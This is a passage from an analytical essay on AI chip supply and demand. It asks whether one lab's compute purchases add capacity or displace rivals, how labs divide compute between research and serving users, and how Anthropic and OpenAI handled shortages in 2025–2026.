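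The share of a lab's demand that is additional also depends on whether its rivals would have used the revenue it takes from them to buy chips for research. Suppose that 70% of Anthropic's customers would otherwise have used a rival and that Anthropic, like OpenAI, divides its compute about evenly between research and serving customers. If the rival would have bought chips only to serve those customers, 65% of Anthropic's demand is additional. If the rival would also have bought chips for research, in the same proportion as Anthropic does, only 30% is additional. The lower figure seems more realistic, since frontier labs spend as much on research as they can raise and more revenue helps them raise more. However, the 70% is a guess, and changing it would change both results.

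#### Investors and lenders

According to Nvidia, global venture funding for AI exceeded $400 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $265 billion in all of 2025, and about 70% of such money goes on compute. The labs were therefore drawing on a growing pool of funding, though a single dominant lab might have attracted much of the same money.

Nvidia's own investments are easier to judge. It has reportedly put up to $30 billion into OpenAI and $10 billion into Anthropic, and Huang says that when Nvidia invests in one lab it invests in all of them, so as not to pick winners. It could afford both, since it also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and buybacks in the quarter to October. If Anthropic didn't exist, Nvidia might have given shareholders the $10 billion too, in which case its investment in Anthropic was new money for AI compute.

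Lenders probably care more about having several labs. A bank or insurance company usually limits how much it lends to any one borrower, so two labs can borrow more than one lab with the same total revenue. When suppliers doubt that one lab can pay, as they did with OpenAI for a few months, they can accept orders from a second lab with its own revenue and guarantors that they would have refused from the first. The companies behind the Broadcom-backed loan intend to finance more than 20 gigawatts the same way through 2028, for OpenAI as well as Anthropic. If the first loan succeeds, it will make later ones cheaper, and Anthropic's deal will have helped finance a rival's chips.

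The strongest case that a lab increases supply rests on the guarantees, loans and leases it brings to the market, because suppliers rely on these when they decide to build. Without Anthropic, most of its customers would have found another lab, but the financing it brought would have been harder to replace. A small startup brings less financing, so its order gives a supplier little reason to build unless a company like Nvidia backs it.

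### How one lab's effect could be measured

Every lab's demand for chips has risen at the same time and for many of the same reasons, so isolating one lab's effect on capacity would require an event that changed only that lab's demand.

Google's sudden increase in TPU orders in the summer of 2025 comes close to a test of this, because much of it was for Anthropic and it surprised TSMC. If TSMC responded by ordering more machines or constructing a building earlier than planned, the order added capacity. If TSMC only moved wafers from one customer to another, the order added none at the time. TSMC's records of the orders it refused that summer and the equipment it bought in the following months would show which happened. Investors' forecasts of TSMC's spending before and after the order are public, but so much other news affects them that they would be poor evidence.

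Service failures could help answer the question about customers. When Claude is unavailable for a few hours, or Anthropic tightens its usage limits, some users go to a rival and others wait or give up. A company like OpenRouter can see what they do. The result would probably understate how many would switch for good, since it isn't worth rebuilding a product around another model for an afternoon. It also wouldn't show how many people started using AI only because of Claude.

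The most informative case might be a lab giving up compute, as Anthropic reportedly did on a small scale when it returned chips to SpaceX. If SpaceX rents those chips to OpenAI or gives them back to xAI, while Nvidia keeps ordering as many parts, then Anthropic had been holding compute that its rivals wanted. If SpaceX instead buys fewer new chips, and Nvidia or TSMC trims its plans, then Anthropic's demand had been supporting production that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Returning a few racks is too small a change to show up in TSMC's budget, but cancelling a multi-gigawatt contract would be large enough.

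## Do rivals train less when they get fewer chips?

If a new lab's order leaves a rival with fewer chips, the rival can choose whether to cut back on experiments, on training the models it will release or on serving its users. Anyone who hopes that a careful lab's purchases will slow its rivals' training is relying on those rivals to choose to cut training.

### How labs divide their compute

In August 2026, Patel estimated that labs usually use 50% of their compute for experiments and other research, 10% for training the models they release, and 40% for serving users. Spending in 2025 looks similar at the two big American labs with available figures. Epoch AI took Anthropic's figures from press reports, and those for two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, from documents the companies published before selling shares.

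| Lab | Period | Research and training | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $10.6 billion (59%) | $7.5 billion (41%) |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million (79%) | $38 million (21%) |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million (95%) | $9 million (5%) |

The OpenAI row is rougher than the others. It uses TechSpot's report of two items from the company's accounts, the research spending that went to Microsoft and the cost of revenue. It assumes both were all compute, and it leaves out research compute that OpenAI rented from anyone else. Sacra, an investor research site, puts the cost of serving users at $8.4 billion, about half of the $16 billion that Epoch AI cites for OpenAI's cloud spending that year.

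Z.ai had so few paying customers that it had almost nothing to cut except research. A rival in that position can't protect its training by limiting customers' usage, so nearly every chip it loses comes out of research and training.

Training the final model takes little of a big lab's compute. Patel says that when Anthropic trained Mythos, one of its strongest models, the first and largest stage used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, when the company had multiple gigawatts. The next stage, in which the model learns from graded attempts at tasks, used even less at any one time. More chips wouldn't necessarily have made the run bigger, because coordinating one run across several sites is hard. Epoch AI found that final training runs were also a minority of research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. In 2024, most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments.

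A lab that lost 10% of its compute could therefore still train its next model at full size. It would more likely run fewer experiments, which would make later models worse or delay them. Patel expects final training to take a larger share of compute as AI does more of the research and models keep learning after release, which would leave labs with less compute to cut elsewhere.

### Anthropic's usage limits in spring 2026

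Anthropic ran short of compute in early 2026, and outsiders could see some of what it cut. From March 13 to 28, it doubled the amount that most subscribers could use outside the busiest weekday hours, 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). Before the promotion ended, it also made Free, Pro and Max users' five-hour allowances run out faster during those busy hours, but left their weekly limits unchanged.

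According to PiunikaWeb (2026), an Anthropic employee said on X that the change would cause about 7% of users to hit limits they wouldn't have hit before. Pro subscribers would notice it most, while only about 2% of people on the most expensive Max plan would see a real difference.

The limits moved use to quieter hours more than they reduced it. A lab needs enough machines for its busiest hour, so spreading out use lets it manage with fewer, even if people use just as much over the week. A source told Axios that Anthropic also scheduled training around peak hours to reduce costs. If that is right, Anthropic gave customers priority over training in the morning, and gave customers who paid more priority over those on cheap plans.

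When the Colossus 1 lease gave it more chips in May, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, and stopped lowering limits at peak hours for Pro and Max users. It said the new capacity would directly help Pro and Max subscribers. Anthropic seems to have put the new chips into serving users first, but it could have moved other machines to research at the same time. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out that the company's prospectus doesn't even give how much contracted capacity suppliers have delivered or how much Anthropic is using.

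Limiting users carries a risk that postponing an experiment doesn't. When Anthropic capped peak use, OpenAI said it would double its own limits.

### What OpenAI cut

OpenAI has taken compute from research to serve users. When its image generator went viral in March 2025, the company didn't have enough machines to keep up. Its president, Greg Brockman, later said that OpenAI moved "a bunch of compute from research" to meet the demand and that this was "sacrificing the future for the present," as quoted by Gizmodo.

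A year later, in March 2026, OpenAI cut a product instead, announcing that it would close Sora, its video generator. In its statement in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), OpenAI mentioned growing demand for compute. Sora had been losing roughly $1 million a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, and OpenAI had reportedly already moved Sora's chips to a new model for coding and business products. If the whole loss went to renting compute, it would have paid for around 30 megawatts, less than 2% of what OpenAI had at the time.

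The length of the shortage may explain why OpenAI chose differently. A surge after a viral launch passes within weeks, and a company can delay experiments that long more easily than it can keep customers waiting. A year-long shortage would set research back further, so it makes more sense to drop the lowest-paying users. If so, a rival whose chips arrive a month late will probably postpone experiments, while one that is short of chips for a year will try to protect its research. The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from two episodes at one company.

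### Are labs moving chips into research?

Patel thinks that labs now favor research, and he said in August that they had been moving compute into it for about three months. He infers this from Anthropic's growth. The company adds more compute in most months than in the month before, but its revenue, which soared early in the year, was no longer growing by increasing amounts. He concludes that more of each new megawatt must be going to research.

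Anthropic's accounts fit this. Strauss and O'Reilly report that its compute costs rose 64% in the second quarter while revenue rose 144%. In the third quarter, compute costs rose 77% and revenue only 47%.

However, about half of the third-quarter bill was for short-term compute at high prices, so the number of machines grew less than the bill did. Demand may also have weakened. Mowshowitz writes that people disliked several of Anthropic's new models and that it struggled against OpenAI that quarter. If research got chips because customer demand fell, the shift doesn't show what Anthropic would cut in a shortage.

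OpenAI shows some sign of the same shift. Sacra gives a projection of $14.1 billion for its cost of serving users in 2026. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spend roughly $50 billion on compute this year, so serving users would take 28% of that, compared with about half in 2025. The two figures come from different sources and may not cover the same costs, but the gap is large.

Patel's explanation is that labs serve users mainly to pay for more research, so as each megawatt earns more, they can use a smaller share of their compute for this. His interviewer asked whether shareholders would accept this shift. If each gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year, a lab with 20 gigawatts that moved another 2 from serving customers to training might give up $200 billion in annual revenue. Patel expects executives and boards to do it anyway, because they think more capable AI will be worth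 far more. Anthropic's new public shareholders will have little power to stop it, since the founders and a trust control the votes.

### Ways to avoid cutting anything

A lab can reduce use by raising its prices, without necessarily losing revenue. If Lisk's lower estimate of demand elasticity, 0.78, held for large changes, a lab that had to cut use by a quarter could do it by raising prices 45%, and its revenue would rise by 8%. At the higher estimate, 1.10, a 30% increase would be enough, and revenue would fall by 3%. Customers who leave over higher prices may not come back when the shortage ends, so labs have a reason to prefer temporary limits. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) describes Anthropic using both, with aggressive caps on developers and a shift to charging by usage.

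A rich lab can also pay more for chips. Anthropic held about $131 billion, by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, when it bought its expensive short-term compute, so it didn't have to take the money from research. A lab with less cash might have to spend less on research to make the same purchase.

Being able to use several kinds of accelerator also helps an individual lab get compute, though it adds little to the total supply. Anthropic can use TPUs, Trainiums or Nvidia GPUs, so it can take whatever a cloud company has available. OpenAI has added Google as a supplier and is starting to deploy its own chips.

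Efficiency improves quickly too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute did about 77% more work. At that rate, a lab that lost a tenth of its serving compute would regain its earlier capacity in a little over two months, but it would still have less than if it had kept the chips, because most of the improvement would have come without the shortage. The loss shrinks only if the shortage leads the lab's engineers to find efficiency gains they would otherwise have missed.

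The last option is to order earlier next time, but that doesn't help right away. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. On that schedule, a lab that found it was short of compute in March 2026 would get its next normally priced capacity between March and September 2027. Until then, it would have to limit users, cut research or pay the short-term price.

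### What lost customers cost later

A lab that turns customers away to protect its research can still end up doing less research later, because customers pay for it. The revenue from each dollar of compute spent serving customers has grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that from August to December 2025, OpenAI earned $6 billion on models that took $4 billion of compute to run, or $1.50 for each dollar. By August 2026, Patel said a lab could earn $50 from $10 of serving compute, or $5 for each dollar.

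Anthropic's accounts make his figure plausible. Sacra calculates that its revenue was 2.08 times its whole compute bill in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. If 40% of that bill was for serving users, each dollar of serving compute earned $5.20 and then $4.30. (This may be somewhat too high, because cloud companies run Claude for some customers on machines that may not appear in Anthropic's bill.)

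The following example, whose numbers are all assumptions, shows how the lost revenue affects research. A lab expects to have 1,000 megawatts for the year and to divide them as Patel describes, with 600 for research and training and 400 for serving users, but it gets only 900. It pays $12 million a year for each megawatt it receives and earns $40 million a year from each one that serves users. The following year, it spends whatever money it has left on compute, with 60% going to research and training.

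A lab with 10% less compute can take the whole loss from serving or cut every use by 10%. There is a theoretical argument for the second option. A developer can often train a model for longer so that it needs less compute to run. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* shows that the most efficient split between training and serving depends only on the rate at which one can be traded for the other. If 10^β times as much training compute reduces the compute needed for serving by a factor of 10^α, then a fraction α / (α + β) should go to training. The total amount of compute doesn't appear in the formula, so the lab should cut both by 10%. However, the formula leaves out experiments, which are the largest use of compute at most labs.

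| | Loss taken from serving | Loss in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Serving compute lost | 100 MW | 40 MW |
| Research and training compute lost this year | 0 | 60 MW |
| Revenue lost | $4.0 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Rent saved | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Net loss of money | $2.8 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Compute that money would have rented next year | 233 MW | 33 MW |
| Part of it for research and training | 140 MW | 20 MW |

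If money limits what the lab can buy next year, protecting research is a mistake, because the lab loses 140 megawatt-years of research and training over the two years, compared with 80 under the proportional cut. But if the lab has plenty of money and can't find more chips, the lost revenue doesn't matter. The lab then loses no research or training if it protects research, and 60 megawatt-years under the proportional cut.

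Which of these limits applies depends on the lab. Anthropic, with its $131 billion, was probably limited by chips in 2026. OpenAI has more reason to worry about revenue. From 2026 to 2030, it expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in, according to Sacra's summary of a Financial Times report.

The example also overstates the cost of turning customers away, because a lab can choose those who pay less than average for the compute they use. Anthropic's roughly 40 million smaller customers brought in only 26% of its revenue in the year to September 2026, while about 11,900 large ones brought in the rest. If the customers turned away were paying just $12 million for each megawatt they used, the lab would save as much in rent as it lost in revenue, and next year's research would be unaffected.

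Even if the whole 10% came out of research and training in proportion, the setback would be modest. A lab that triples its compute every year and has 10% less than it planned is about five weeks behind.

### Do rivals order more because they have a competitor?

A new competitor may also make rivals want more compute, and a small increase in their demand is enough to cancel the displacement. In the original one-gigawatt example, with a supply elasticity of 0.2, rivals lost about 0.12 gigawatts. If they respond by ordering 0.13 gigawatts more than they would have wanted at the same price, they end up with as much as before. That is an increase of about 2% in their orders if suppliers sell 20 gigawatts a year and rivals buy 30% of it. Other buyers then lose 0.78 gigawatts instead of 0.69, and supply grows by 0.22 instead of 0.20. Rivals can make up the loss this way only where price decides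 who gets chips. In a queue, their extra orders go to the back and can't replace the chips they are missing now.

Some labs' public statements suggest that they care how much compute their competitors have. Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* reports that, at an event in June 2026, Brockman suggested the lab with the most compute will win if the leading labs' models keep improving fast and at about the same pace. Mark Zuckerberg promised Meta's lab "industry-leading levels of compute," a target that rises whenever a competitor buys more. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Anthropic's prospectus, the company claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, which would take a lot of research compute.

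None of these statements links a particular order to a particular competitor, and Google and xAI don't seem to have made comparable ones. Both have even sold compute to Anthropic. SpaceX did so while training its next model, Grok 5, according to the filing that Willison (2026) quotes.

OpenAI's purchases don't show an obvious reaction either. Its planned compute spending for 2026 is about three times the previous year's, but its power capacity was already tripling every year in 2024, when Anthropic was much smaller. If Anthropic's rise had made OpenAI order much more, OpenAI's growth should have sped up. But OpenAI may have tried to grow faster and failed to get the chips. Companies' growth also usually slows as they get bigger, so OpenAI's might have slowed without a strong competitor.

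Competition has more clearly affected how OpenAI uses the chips it has. Inc. links Sora's closure to OpenAI's need to put compute into coding models to compete with Anthropic, and cites a report that employees had called Sora a drag on computing resources "during a time of heightened competition." The Decoder likewise says OpenAI's move toward coding tools and business customers mirrors Anthropic. In that case, competition from a safety-focused lab led its largest rival to put more compute into the models where they compete most directly.
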